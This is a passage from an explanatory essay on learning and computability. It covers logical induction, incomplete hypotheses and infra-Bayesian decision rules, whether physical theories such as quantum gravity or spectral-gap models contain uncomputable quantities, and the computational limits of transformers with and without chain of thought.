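For most halting questions, the AI will have no proof either way and will need a probability. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because anything that follows logically from a certain statement must also be certain. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that can be uncertain about such facts. The program assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language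 and revises them every day, while a slow proof search supplies new theorems.

The probabilities are prices in an imaginary stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each trader is a betting strategy whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The program must set prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

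*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares in a sentence paid out only when someone proved it, their price would measure the chance of a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems proved so far. A sentence that nobody can prove or disprove can therefore keep a price between $0 and $1, and in the long run the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1.

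To see how the traders force the prices to be reasonable, suppose a short, fast program lists programs that all halt, each after a much longer time than the one before. If, on infinitely many days n, the price of "program n halts" were 90 cents or less, a trader could buy one share, wait until the proof search confirmed that the program halts, collect $1, and buy another the next time the price was that low. Each round would earn at least 10 cents, so the trader would make unlimited profits from a stake of 90 cents. The pricing rule forbids this, so the price can be that low on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any price below $1, so the price on day n approaches $1, even if it takes far more than n days to confirm that program n halts.

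Garrabrant and colleagues prove three results about halting for lists that a fast program can write out:

- If every program on the list halts, the probability on day n that program n halts approaches 1.
- If every program provably never halts, this probability approaches 0.
- If no program on the list halts, but perhaps nobody can prove it, the probability on day n that program n halts within f(n) steps approaches 0, for every computable function f.

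The program C is an example of the last kind. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, C never halts, but the axioms can't prove this. The learner comes to expect that C won't halt within any time limit that a program can calculate, but the probability it assigns to C halting at all never approaches zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share in "C halts" for 50 cents when the price fell below 50 cents, another for 25 cents when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for less than $1 in total, and the axioms could never prove them worthless.

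A learner of this kind can also give a positive probability to the box being a halting oracle. Garrabrant and colleagues allow the language to contain new symbols for observations, so each answer the box gives can have its own symbol. They prove that if a program can list a set of sentences that is consistent with the axioms, then the limiting probability that all the sentences are true is above zero. The sentences "the box answers 'halts' to question n if and only if program n halts" form such a set. The theorem doesn't apply to the list of true answers, because no program can produce that list. So the learner can give the oracle hypothesis a positive probability without knowing what an oracle would answer.

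Solomonoff induction can't give a positive probability even to the weaker hypothesis that the box answers according to some complete set of truths consistent with Peano arithmetic. If it did, a program that tossed coins would have a positive chance of printing such a set, and no program does. This argument doesn't apply to the limiting prices in logical induction, because no program can approximate them from below.

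The learner can also reason on the assumption that the box is an oracle. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the learner conditions its probabilities on a list of sentences that a fast program can write out, the conditional probabilities satisfy the same pricing rule, with those sentences as extra axioms. Once the learner conditions on the box's answer that G never halts, its probability for Goldbach's conjecture approaches 1.

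Garrabrant and colleagues call their program impractical. Its guarantees hold only in the limit or after an unknown and possibly very long time, so they don't restrict the prices on any particular day. All the theorems would still hold if every price on day 23 were set to zero. The program also doesn't make decisions. But it does show that a computable learner can make some use of a hypothesis about uncomputable facts.

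### Hypotheses that leave some observations open

Once an oracle has answered "halts" for p, it must also answer "halts" for "p or q". This rule is an incomplete hypothesis about the box. The standard example is the stream from the section on halting oracles, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalized form of Solomonoff induction always learns to predict the repeated bits, while the ordinary form M can fail to.

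Their proof that M can fail begins by constructing a string after which M gives almost no probability to any further bit. A program approximates M from below, and whenever the probability of the string followed by one of the two possible next bits rises above 2^(−100), the program adds the other bit. Each addition lowers the string's probability by at least 2^(−100), so there can be at most 2^100 additions. When they stop, the two possible continuations have a combined probability of at most 2^(−99). But the string has a short description, consisting of the program's fixed instructions and the number 100, which takes about 14 bits. If the instructions take 50 bits, the string has a probability of at least 2^(−64). Given the string, M's probability that any further bit will appear is therefore at most 2^(−35), or about one in 34 billion.

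Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together, replacing 100 with larger and larger numbers, and then write every bit twice. On the resulting stream, M's probability for the second copy of a bit keeps falling below some fixed number less than 1.

The theorem for the normalized form requires a rule to signal when it has no prediction to make. Consider a rule for a halting box that runs the program in question and predicts "halts" if it stops. Its predictions are always correct, but it doesn't meet the requirement, because if the program never stops, the rule runs forever without signaling that it has no prediction. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules of this kind in general.

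#### Sets of probability measures

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents an incomplete hypothesis as a set of probability measures instead of a single one. The set for the repeated bits contains every measure under which each even-numbered bit is certain to match the bit before it. These include measures that make the odd-numbered bits all zeros, fair coin tosses or the halting sequence, and the set doesn't assign probabilities to these possibilities. The set must be convex, meaning any weighted average of two of its measures is also in it.

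A set can also express partial knowledge of a single observation. Suppose a sensor gives one of three readings, and 30% of the time it gives a random reading instead of the real one. Every reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring. The set of all measures that satisfy this condition describes the sensor and leaves everything else open.

Kosoy proves that, under mild technical conditions, for every list of such sets there is a forecaster whose forecasts approach each set that contains the true measure, with probability 1. This holds even if an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses the data, as long as the data obey the hypothesis. For the repeated bits, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the next pair will match, and that the pair a thousand places later will too.

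The proof uses a market much like the one in logical induction. Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance that a bit will repeat the one before it. A gambler who accepts the hypothesis pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bit repeats, making 30 cents if it does. The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers together never make a net profit. A gambler with a limited stake can therefore win only a limited amount, so the price of the ticket must approach $1.

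This theorem shows that a forecaster exists, but not that a program can do the forecasting. It doesn't require the hypotheses to be computable. The list could include "this box is a halting oracle" as a complete hypothesis, but then no program could produce the forecasts, because from some point on they would reveal the correct halting answers.

#### A limit on the cost of learning a rule

Kusum gives an explicit limit on how much a predictor loses while it learns an incomplete hypothesis. The predictor is the one from the previous section that uses a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that call it. The proof compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis. At even positions, the hybrid follows the rule and assigns the repeated bit probability 1. At odd positions, where the rule makes no prediction, it copies the predictor's forecasts.

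A program can calculate the hybrid from the predictor's forecasts, so the hybrid is one of the hypotheses that the predictor dominates. The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds the hybrid's by at most the length of the rule's description plus a constant. The two have the same loss at odd positions, where their forecasts are identical, and the hybrid has no loss at even positions. So the same bound limits the predictor's total loss on the repeated bits, however long the stream continues. If this bound is 100 bits, the predictor gives the correct value of a repeated bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times.

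This is much better than Bauwens and Kuznetsov's exponential limit for the ordinary normalized predictor. But Kusum's argument doesn't apply to ordinary Solomonoff induction. No program can compute M's forecasts, so the hybrid may fall outside the class that M dominates.

The method also works when a rule gives only a range for the next probability, as with the noisy sensor, if there are two possible readings. The hybrid then moves each forecast to the nearest value in the range. With the same 100 bits, the predictor's forecast is more than 0.1 outside the range at most about 3,470 times on average. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether normalized Solomonoff induction learns rules that specify probabilities instead of definite bits. Kusum answers yes for the reflective predictor, but the question remains open for the ordinary one.

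#### The same idea in an ordinary program

A program without an oracle can use the same trick if it starts with a finite list of computable rules, each of which outputs either a prediction or a signal that it has none. The program gives each rule a weight, and its forecast is the weighted average of the available predictions. It treats the rules that made no prediction as if they had made this forecast, so their weights don't change. Kosoy points out that online learning researchers study a similar setting under the name "sleeping experts".

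Suppose the list contains two rules with equal weights. One gives every bit a probability of one half, and the other predicts only that each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. At the first even position, the learner gives a repeat a probability of 75%, the average of 50% and 100%. The bit repeats, so the second rule now has two thirds of the weight, and the learner gives a repeat at the next even position a probability of 83%. After another repeat, the probability rises to 90%. The learner's total loss on the repeated bits never exceeds one bit. With 1,000 rules of equal weight, the loss would be at most about ten bits.

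One rule on the list could predict the box's answer to "p or q" from its earlier answers about p and q. If the box is an oracle, the learner soon relies on this rule, although it may be unable to predict the box's next answer about a single program. If the box breaks the rule even once, the rule's weight falls to zero. Putnam's diagonal argument still applies, so no such list can cover every computable pattern. But the learner, an ordinary program, is using consequences of a hypothesis whose full predictions it can't compute.

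### Choosing when the probabilities are incomplete

A learner that maximizes its expected reward needs a probability for every outcome that affects the reward, but an incomplete hypothesis doesn't supply all of these. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, resolves this by considering the worst case. For each plan, the learner finds the measure in the hypothesis's set that gives the lowest expected reward. It then chooses the plan for which this lowest value is highest. If it has several incomplete hypotheses, it finds the lowest expected reward under each and takes a weighted average.

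Suppose the learner gives 90% weight to the hypothesis that the box's answers obey the rule for "p or q", and 10% to the hypothesis that the box might answer anything. The box has just answered "halts" for p, and a ticket pays $1 if it next answers "halts" for "p or q". The ticket is certain to pay under the first hypothesis and pays nothing in the worst case under the second, so it is worth 90 cents to the learner.

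Now suppose the next question is about an unrelated program r. One ticket pays $1 if the box answers "halts", and another pays $1 if it answers "never halts". Under both hypotheses, either ticket could be certain to lose, so each is worth nothing on its own. Together they are worth $1, because one of them must pay. An ordinary Bayesian would have to give the two tickets separate values that add up to $1, even with no evidence about r.

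The learner also has to update the set as it observes more. If it only conditioned each measure on the record so far, a different measure might become the worst case, and the learner might abandon the plan it had judged best at the start. To prevent this, infra-Bayesianism also keeps, with each measure, the probability that the measure gave to the record and the reward that the plan would have earned if something else had happened.

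The worst-case rule makes the learner very cautious. It would refuse to pay even a cent for the ticket on "halts", even if most of the programs it had asked about had halted. To use that evidence, it would need another incomplete hypothesis, such as "the box answers 'halts' to at least 60% of questions like this one". Finding the worst case among infinitely many measures can also be hard or impossible for a program. It was easy for the tickets because only one answer mattered.

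### Is the hypothesis itself computable?

A programmed learner uses ordinary computation to get every proof, price and forecast that it extracts from a hypothesis. This is why Kosoy wrote that "there is a sense in which the hypothesis itself is computable" when discussing the hypothesis that a box answers halting questions according to some model of Peano arithmetic. If a hypothesis is just what a learner can extract from it, the programmer was right that an AI's hypotheses must be computable, but this requirement allows hypotheses about halting oracles.

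Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a philosophical reason to require computability. Some philosophers judge beliefs by the standard of an ideal reasoner with unlimited powers, while others adjust the standard to each reasoner's memory and speed. Lopez-Wild proposes a position in between, which ignores limits of time and memory but requires the reasoner's probabilities to be computable. On this view, people and machines have no obligation to meet a standard that no computable reasoner could meet even in principle.

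This restricts the learner's probabilities, but not what they can be about. In logical induction, the price of "the box is a halting oracle" on any given day is computable. However, these daily prices don't fully obey the laws of probability. The limiting prices do, but they are no more computable than the probabilities in Mercier and colleagues' framework. By Lopez-Wild's principle, a bounded learner would not be obliged to be fully coherent about arithmetic.

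On the opposing view, a hypothesis means more than the predictions anyone extracts from it. In the replies to King's defence of Solomonoff induction, one commenter pointed out that a human can say "suppose the world is non-computable", and asked how a program could express this. King answered that a program could do it the same way a human does, and that GPT-4 can produce the sentence. The commenter replied that the programs in Solomonoff induction don't make statements in English. An instruction such as "add 1 to register A" refers to the machine, not to the world. If a program calculates with rounded numbers, nothing in it shows whether the world's quantities are themselves rounded or the program is approximating exact ones. Scientists also use rounded numbers, but they can say which they mean.

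The objection is stronger against a program that only prints predictions than against a learner that stores sentences. A logical inductor can express the claim that the box matches the halting problem as a sentence, and reason about it separately from the box's next answer. But the sentence and its axioms also fit Kosoy's false oracle, so they don't fully determine what "halts" means. Whether people can do better is disputed, since they also learn arithmetic from finitely many examples and rules.

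The two views differ on what happens when a learner adopts new axioms. A learner that adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent can prove that C never halts, and so that a box that outputs "halts" for C is not an oracle. If a hypothesis is only what the learner can derive from it, the learner has replaced its hypothesis about the box with a stronger one. If the hypothesis was always about actual halting, the learner has discovered more of what that same hypothesis implies. The stronger axioms still leave some halting questions open, so the same issue arises whenever the learner adds more.

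A hypothesis that an AI can't compute can also affect what it does if its goal refers to halting. Suppose an AI based on logical induction has to choose a machine that will never halt. Its probability that the first machine, C, halts has settled at 10%. The second machine has a 5% chance of breaking down tomorrow and will otherwise run forever. The AI would choose the second machine. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, C halts only in non-standard models, so the AI would be accepting a real risk to avoid an event that can't happen at any actual time. Its designers could prevent this by replacing the uncomputable question with a computable one, asking for a machine that won't halt within some stated number of steps. The AI's probability that C halts by then approaches zero.

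## Does known physics contain anything uncomputable to learn?

Nobody has found a halting oracle in nature, and Dai's aliens are fictional. But an ordinary physical theory could raise the same problem if it predicted numbers that no program can calculate. In *Computability and physical theories*, Geroch and Hartle (1986) asked whether physicists might one day have to accept such a theory. They concluded that the familiar theories are computable but that quantum gravity might not be.

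### Measurable numbers

A number is computable if a program can approximate it to any stated accuracy. By analogy, Geroch and Hartle call a number measurable if a technician with unprepared raw materials and a finite list of instructions can obtain it to within any allowed error. For example, π is measurable because the technician can turn a metal disk on a lathe and divide its circumference by its diameter, taking more care when the allowed error is smaller.

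The raw materials must be unprepared because otherwise every number would count as measurable. Someone could give the technician two metal rods whose lengths had any ratio. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so the exact ratio of two arbitrary rods' lengths, if there is one, is almost certainly uncomputable too. That ratio would be a property of the rods, not a prediction of any theory.

Every computable number is measurable, since a technician can build a computer and run the program. Geroch and Hartle ask whether every measurable number that a theory specifies is also computable. Physicists can use quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged matter, to work out how to measure the strength of the electromagnetic force, but they get its value from experiment and not from the theory, so the question doesn't arise for that number. In theories based on differential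 equations, the measurable numbers do seem to be computable, because a computer can solve the equations numerically.

In quantum gravity, however, some predictions may be uncomputable. In one approach, a prediction is a weighted average over all the four-dimensional shapes that a closed universe could have. To calculate it, one can build each shape from n points, joined into four-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and then let n grow. The same shape can be built in many ways, but the average should count it only once. No program can decide, for every pair of these constructions, whether they have the same shape, so the obvious method of calculating the average fails.

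This doesn't prove that the average is uncomputable, as Geroch and Hartle show with two sums over a numbered list of all programs and their inputs. The first, K, adds up 3^(−n) for every program n that halts. K is uncomputable, because anyone who could calculate it accurately enough could work out which programs halt. The second, M, divides each of these terms by L(n), the number of steps that program n takes. M can be calculated to good accuracy, because a program that is still running after a million steps can add at most a millionth of 3^(−n) and can be ignored. Someone might find a similar shortcut for quantum gravity, or theorists might decide that the sum should include the duplicates after all.

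### Finding one digit at a time

Suppose physicists accepted a theory that predicted the value K for some experiment. The prediction would be definite, and they could calculate part of it. Once they knew which of the first five programs halt, they would know K to within a range of 1/486. Settling the next five would narrow the range to 1/118,098. Each further decimal digit would require finding out whether about two more programs halt, and some of these would need new kinds of proof, as the undecided Busy Beaver machines do.

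As with a halting box, waiting would expose only one kind of error. Running all the programs gives lower bounds on K that rise over time. If the measured value is too low, the bounds eventually exceed it, which refutes the theory. To show that the value is too high, the physicists need proofs that certain programs never halt.

Geroch and Hartle imagine a physicist who calculates a prediction to within 10%, works much harder to reach 1%, and needs still more new ideas to reach 0.1%. They consider this inconvenient but "far from a disaster for physics". They think experience with particular theories has settled whether physicists should require simplicity or elegance better than general argument has, and they see the question of requiring an algorithm as similar.

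A computer with one fixed method of proof would eventually reach a digit of K that it could not work out. Whether people could always continue depends on whether human invention is computable, which Putnam's argument did not settle. An exact Solomonoff learner would do better than either, predicting all but a few of the digits, because in base 3 they are the halting answers in order.

### A wave with an uncomputable height

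Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that the wave equation, which describes sound and light, can turn a computable initial wave into an uncomputable one. Geroch and Hartle cite their work and remark that, for equations of this type, a technician needs considerable control over the initial conditions.

The sums K and M provide a simplified example. Take a wave in three-dimensional space that starts at rest and whose height depends only on the distance r from a central point. If waves travel at speed 1, the height at the centre at time 1 equals the initial height at r = 1 plus the initial slope there. Now build the initial wave, near r = 1, by adding a ripple for each program n that halts:

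3^(−n) · sin(L(n) · (r − 1)) / L(n)

No ripple is higher than 3^(−n)/L(n), so a program can calculate the initial heights to any accuracy, for the same reason that it can calculate M. At r = 1, each ripple has height zero and slope 3^(−n). The slopes add up to K, so the height at the centre at time 1 is K.

The initial wave would be hard to prepare. Suppose program 1 halts after 10^17 steps. Leaving out its ripple would change the initial heights by less than 10^(−17), but the final height at the centre would be wrong by one third. If the unit of distance is a metre, the ripple's wavelength is also smaller than an atomic nucleus. A technician would have to control the slopes as well as the heights, and the slope at r = 1 is K itself. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong proved in 2002 that a program can calculate the later wave if it also receives the initial slopes. The wave equation therefore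 doesn't solve the halting problem, because the technician would have to build the uncomputable number K into the initial wave before the later wave could reveal it.

### Materials with an undecidable energy gap

The spectral gap of a material, the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest, affects much of its behaviour at low temperatures. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, prove that no program can determine from the forces between neighbouring particles whether a material has a gap. Their proof uses a square grid of quantum particles that has the same forces everywhere and grows without limit. For each number n, they construct forces that produce a gap of at least 1 if a certain universal Turing machine halts on input n, and no gap if it runs forever.

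The lowest-energy state of part of this system encodes all the steps of a computation at once. A pattern of tiles divides the grid into overlapping squares of many sizes, and a copy of the machine runs along one edge of each square, with as much tape as the edge allows. Halting raises the energy, so if the machine halts, every large enough square adds to the total, and the number of such squares grows with the area of the grid. This energy pushes all these states far above a separate state with energy zero, which leaves a gap. If the machine never halts, the states stay low and fill the gap.

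The usual objection is that real materials are finite, and a computer can in principle calculate the energies of any finite grid. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder makes the general point on her blog Backreaction (2020), noting that nobody ever needs the answers to infinitely many halting questions. Cubitt and colleagues are concerned with how physicists extrapolate from grids of increasing size. One of their grids could seem to have no gap until it reached a certain size, when a gap of 1 would suddenly appear. No program can calculate that size from the forces, so extrapolation must sometimes fail.

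They also concede that their models are highly artificial and that they don't know whether small changes to the forces would destroy the effect. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, show that one small change does destroy it in a later version that uses a chain of particles instead of a grid. Markers divide the chain into segments, each of which runs the machine. Each marker raises the energy by 1/2, and its segment lowers it by almost exactly the same amount. The net reduction is at most 2^(−2^w) for a segment of w particles, and the construction depends on it.

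If each marker adds slightly more energy, the reduction in energy from a long segment is too small to offset it. With an extra 10^(−18) per marker, segments of six or more particles no longer lower the energy, so a machine that needs that much room to halt has no effect on the gap. A program can then determine whether there is a gap by checking a finite number of chain lengths. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to build such a chain, although other kinds of imperfection might do less damage.

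### Infinite time before a deadline

General relativity allows clocks on different paths to measure very different amounts of time. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run for an infinite time on one path while an observer on another path waits for only a finite time, after which the computer's whole path lies in the observer's past. If the computer is set to send a signal when its program halts, an observer who has received no signal by then knows that the program never halts. Unlike the infinitely fast computer described earlier, this one takes an ordinary amount of time for each step, as measured by its own clock.

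The standard example is an idealized rotating black hole, with the computer outside and the observer falling towards an inner horizon. The observer would receive light from the entire future of the outside universe in a finite time. The energy of this light would grow without limit and probably destroy the observer and the inner horizon. The computer would also need unlimited memory and power, and it would have to never break down. According to standard calculations, a real black hole would evaporate after a finite time.

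General relativity may also be unreliable in such places. Romero (2026) argues in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* that singularities are failures of the theory's models, not physical objects, and that the theory can't describe everything that happens inside black holes. Romero also cites theorems by Malament and John Manchak, according to which an observer making only local measurements can't determine the overall structure of spacetime. An observer inside a Malament–Hogarth spacetime might therefore never be able to confirm that they are in one.

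### How many digits can an experiment deliver?

In *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms* (2009), Beggs, Costa and Tucker consider a computer that controls a physical experiment and uses the results as an oracle. One of their experiments measures an unknown mass by colliding particles according to Newton's laws. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), the computer in such a setup writes down a question and pauses while the experiment runs. If the experiment finishes within a time limit, the computer receives the result. Otherwise it receives "timeout".

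The time limit matters because comparing nearly equal masses is slow. Suppose the unknown mass, x kilograms, is at rest, and the computer fires a test mass of m kilograms at it at one metre per second. If the collision loses no energy, the test mass continues forward when m is greater than x and bounces back when m is smaller. Its speed afterwards is |m − x|/(m + x) metres per second. If both masses are about half a kilogram and the detectors are a metre away, the test mass takes about 1/|m − x| seconds to reach a detector.

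The computer can find the binary digits of x one at a time by repeatedly halving the range in which x might lie. Finding the 20th digit may require comparing masses that differ by about a millionth of a kilogram, which would take about 12 days. The 40th may take about 35,000 years. In t seconds, the computer can find only about log₂ t digits. If x equaled Chaitin's omega, the first 40 digits would be enough to determine which programs of up to 40 bits halt. But somebody would have had to make an object with exactly that mass, and Geroch and Hartle would reject it as prepared material.

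This calculation assumes perfect particles and exact test masses. Beggs and colleagues suggest that even such ideal experiments obey a new kind of uncertainty principle, which limits what an algorithm can find out by measurement. In a real experiment, if random errors are independent and average out to zero, halving the remaining error takes four times as many repetitions, so 20 more binary digits take about a trillion times as many. A constant bias in the instrument doesn't average out, so it limits the number of reliable digits however long the experiment continues.

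### Does undecidability rule out a theory of everything?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues claim that no purely algorithmic theory can describe all of physics. They assume that a theory of quantum gravity would consist of a finite set of consistent axioms that can express arithmetic, with mechanical rules of proof. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in the theory's language would have no proof within it. They say that these statements correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that a complete theory also needs a "truth predicate", whose axioms no program can list, and that this predicate would be a real part of nature. Since a computer simulation runs an algorithm, they also conclude that our universe can't be a simulation.

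Faizal and colleagues' argument is weak where it moves from unprovable statements to physical facts that no program can produce. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short comment written as a personal project, illustrates the problem with Conway's Game of Life. No program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but a simple program can calculate the grid at any chosen step. Undecidability would prevent a simulation of nature only if getting from one moment to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and Faizal and colleagues don't show that it does. Their examples include the spectral gap, which is undecidable only for infinite systems.

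Faizal and colleagues also misstate a theorem of Gregory Chaitin. He showed that a formal system can't prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above a certain limit. They claim that every sentence with a complexity above the limit is undecidable. But if r is a string of a million random digits, the sentence "r = r" is very complex and has a one-line proof.

Romero argues that Gödel's theorem rules out one complete axiom system for all of mathematics, but doesn't stop physicists from writing axioms for a particular theory. If they need a result that those axioms don't prove, they can adopt different ones. This answers the claim that a physical theory can't have axioms, though no finite set of added axioms would settle every halting question.

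Hossenfelder objected that the argument assumes its conclusion. Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025) quotes her reply that nobody has ever measured a provably uncomputable quantity, and that the known examples all involve a limit at infinity. She suggests this might be evidence that we are part of an algorithm ourselves. That claim is also hard to support from measurements alone, because any finite record is computable, whether or not nature is.

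### What a finite set of noisy readings could show

In the wave example, measuring K to within a millionth would be enough to determine which of the first 11 programs on the list halt. But an observer who got an unexpected value would have good reason to suspect an error in the initial wave, because leaving out one invisible ripple can change the result greatly. The measurement would be evidence about the programs only if the observer had some other reason to trust the slopes.

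A finite sample of the material is in effect a slow computer. If the forces were exactly those in the grid model, the sudden appearance of a gap would show that the machine halts. If no gap appeared, the machine might still halt on a larger grid. An observer would have to know the forces extremely well to conclude from a gap that the machine halts, and could find this out more easily by running the program.

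In the black-hole case, the observer could check a signal that included the program's running time, as with Taylor's constructive halting oracle. Silence would be much harder to interpret, because it might mean that the program never halts, that the computer broke down, or that this part of spacetime lacks the right structure. To conclude that the program never halts, the observer would have to rely on a theory of spacetime and on the machine working reliably for infinite time.

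An observer could test a theory of quantum gravity by comparing the readings with as many digits as theorists had calculated. Agreement would support the theory, and clear disagreement would count against it. The observer could not tell from the readings whether an algorithm exists for the remaining digits, because that is a mathematical question about the theory. Finding one would make those digits easier to calculate but would not change the existing evidence.

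## What do limits of time and memory add for present AI systems?

Present AI systems run out of memory and time long before they reach the limits of computability. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory stores 128 billion bits, so its memory has 2^(128 billion) possible states. Strictly speaking, the laptop is therefore a finite-state machine rather than a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the latest input.

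The halting problem is solvable for a laptop that receives no further input, because a machine with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. If it is still running after as many steps as it has possible states, it will never stop. But even a device with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, so nobody could wait that long.

A Turing machine is still a more useful description of a laptop than a finite-state machine. A program for adding whole numbers takes a few lines and works for numbers of any length. A table of the laptop's states would be too large to write down and would have to be replaced after a memory upgrade. Kosoy grants that a finite-state machine describes a human brain more precisely, and that even this ignores the brain's limited lifespan, but defends the Turing machine as an approximation that improves as memory and time increase.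 More memory brings a laptop closer to a Turing machine but not to a halting oracle. Kosoy doubts that any useful approximation treats a brain as a hypercomputer.

### Computable but out of reach

Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* illustrates the difference between computable and feasible problems with a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof in a standard formal system, but a program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every possible string. If n is 1,000 and the symbols are bits, there are about 10^301 strings, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer could check them all.

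Gödel saw that a much faster method might exist. If its running time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. The original problem would still be unsolvable, but this would hardly matter, because nobody needs proofs too long to read. Dai and Finney argued about the P versus NP question, which is whether there is a method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

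The answers of a halting oracle are an extreme case of the same gap. For the first 2^m programs in order of length, the number that halt is enough to recover all the answers, so they have a description only slightly longer than m bits. But recovering the answers means running the programs until that many have stopped. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, this takes more than f(m) steps once m is large enough. The reason is that one program works out f(m), counts to that number and stops. It consists of a few fixed instructions and the number m, which takes only ten bits when m is 1,000, so for large enough m it is among the first 2^m programs, and the computer has to wait for it to stop.

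A learner that can't wait this long needs a longer description. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, quote the half of Barzdiņš's lemma that deals with time limits. By this result, some recursively enumerable set needs long programs under every computable time limit. For each limit t, there is a fraction c between 0 and 1 such that any program that prints the first n answers about membership in the set within t(n) steps is at least cn bits long. If c were 1%, the first 2^20 answers (about a million) would take at least about 10,500 bits, compared with about 20 bits plus a constant without the time limit.

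The predictions of any computable learner that always answers can be used to compress the answers to about as many bits as the learner's total log loss. Decoding them means running the learner again, which takes a computable amount of time. So the learner's loss on this set of questions must grow in proportion to the number of answers, while the loss of Solomonoff induction grows only about logarithmically. This one set is hard for all such learners, whereas Putnam had to construct a different sequence for each. But the fraction c depends on the time limit and could be tiny for a slow enough learner.

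Daylight and colleagues prove that for every computable time limit, there are infinitely many computable sequences whose first n bits take at least n/4 − log n bits to describe within that limit. For the first million bits, that is about 249,980 bits. Without the limit, a program of fixed length can print the whole sequence. It runs every program below a certain length up to the time limit, then chooses bits that none of them printed.

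#### Pseudorandom sequences

Those sequences take an extremely long time to generate. Cryptographers use sequences that a computer can generate quickly but, as far as anyone knows, can't quickly predict. A pseudorandom generator, as Aaronson defines it, turns a short random seed into a long string in which no efficient algorithm can detect any regularity. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. But there are many plausible candidates, and modern cryptography relies on at least some of them working.

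Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Solomonoff induction's total loss is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator's program, because one program in the mixture contains the right seed. A fast learner can't try all 2^256 seeds (about 10^77), and if the generator is secure, no quicker method will help, so it loses almost one bit on every symbol. It would do about equally badly on the digits of Chaitin's omega, which no program can generate. A fair coin is the best model available to this learner for both streams, even though the first is computable.

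#### An ordinary computer too large to check

An ordinary chip can raise the same doubt as a halting box. Suppose it compares two 64-bit numbers and outputs which is larger. There are 2^128 possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

People trust the chip, as they trust a pocket calculator, because they know how it works. Kosoy mentions that a tester who can reliably erase the machine's memory can run stronger checks than ordinary interactive proofs. The tester would then need a reason to believe the memory was gone.

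### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for each possible next token. One such calculation is called a forward pass, and the context window holds the limited number of tokens it can read. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) treats a trained transformer as a fixed function from the contents of its window to these probabilities. The window has finitely many possible contents, so a table could in principle replace the function. A single pass is therefore not Turing complete.

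A transformer's depth is a tighter limit, because the model processes all the tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A long calculation fits into one pass only if it can be divided into parallel parts. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers that compare a pass to a TC⁰ circuit, which has a fixed depth and gates that can count their inputs.

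*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) describes a transformer that imitates a finite-state machine in one pass. Suppose the machine reads 1,024 symbols. For each symbol, a small table shows which state follows each possible state. The transformer can combine neighbouring tables in pairs, which leaves 512 tables, then 256, and so on. After ten rounds, one table remains for the whole input. Doubling the input adds a round, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use this method only on inputs up to a certain length.

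### What written-out reasoning adds

In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It performs another pass for every token, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote. The text then works like the tape of a Turing machine, a comparison that *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) also makes. According to the survey, the first proof that transformers are Turing complete assumed that they calculate with arbitrary precision, have access to the position of every token, and use "hard-max attention", which takes information only from the tokens with the highest score. Real transformers spread their attention over all tokens and round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer.

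Later proofs make weaker assumptions. Li and Wang prove in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) that transformers with fixed precision and a fixed number of parameters are Turing complete if the context window grows with the memory the task requires. Their transformer treats the window as a queue, reading from the front and adding to the back. If the window can grow polynomially with the input's length, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

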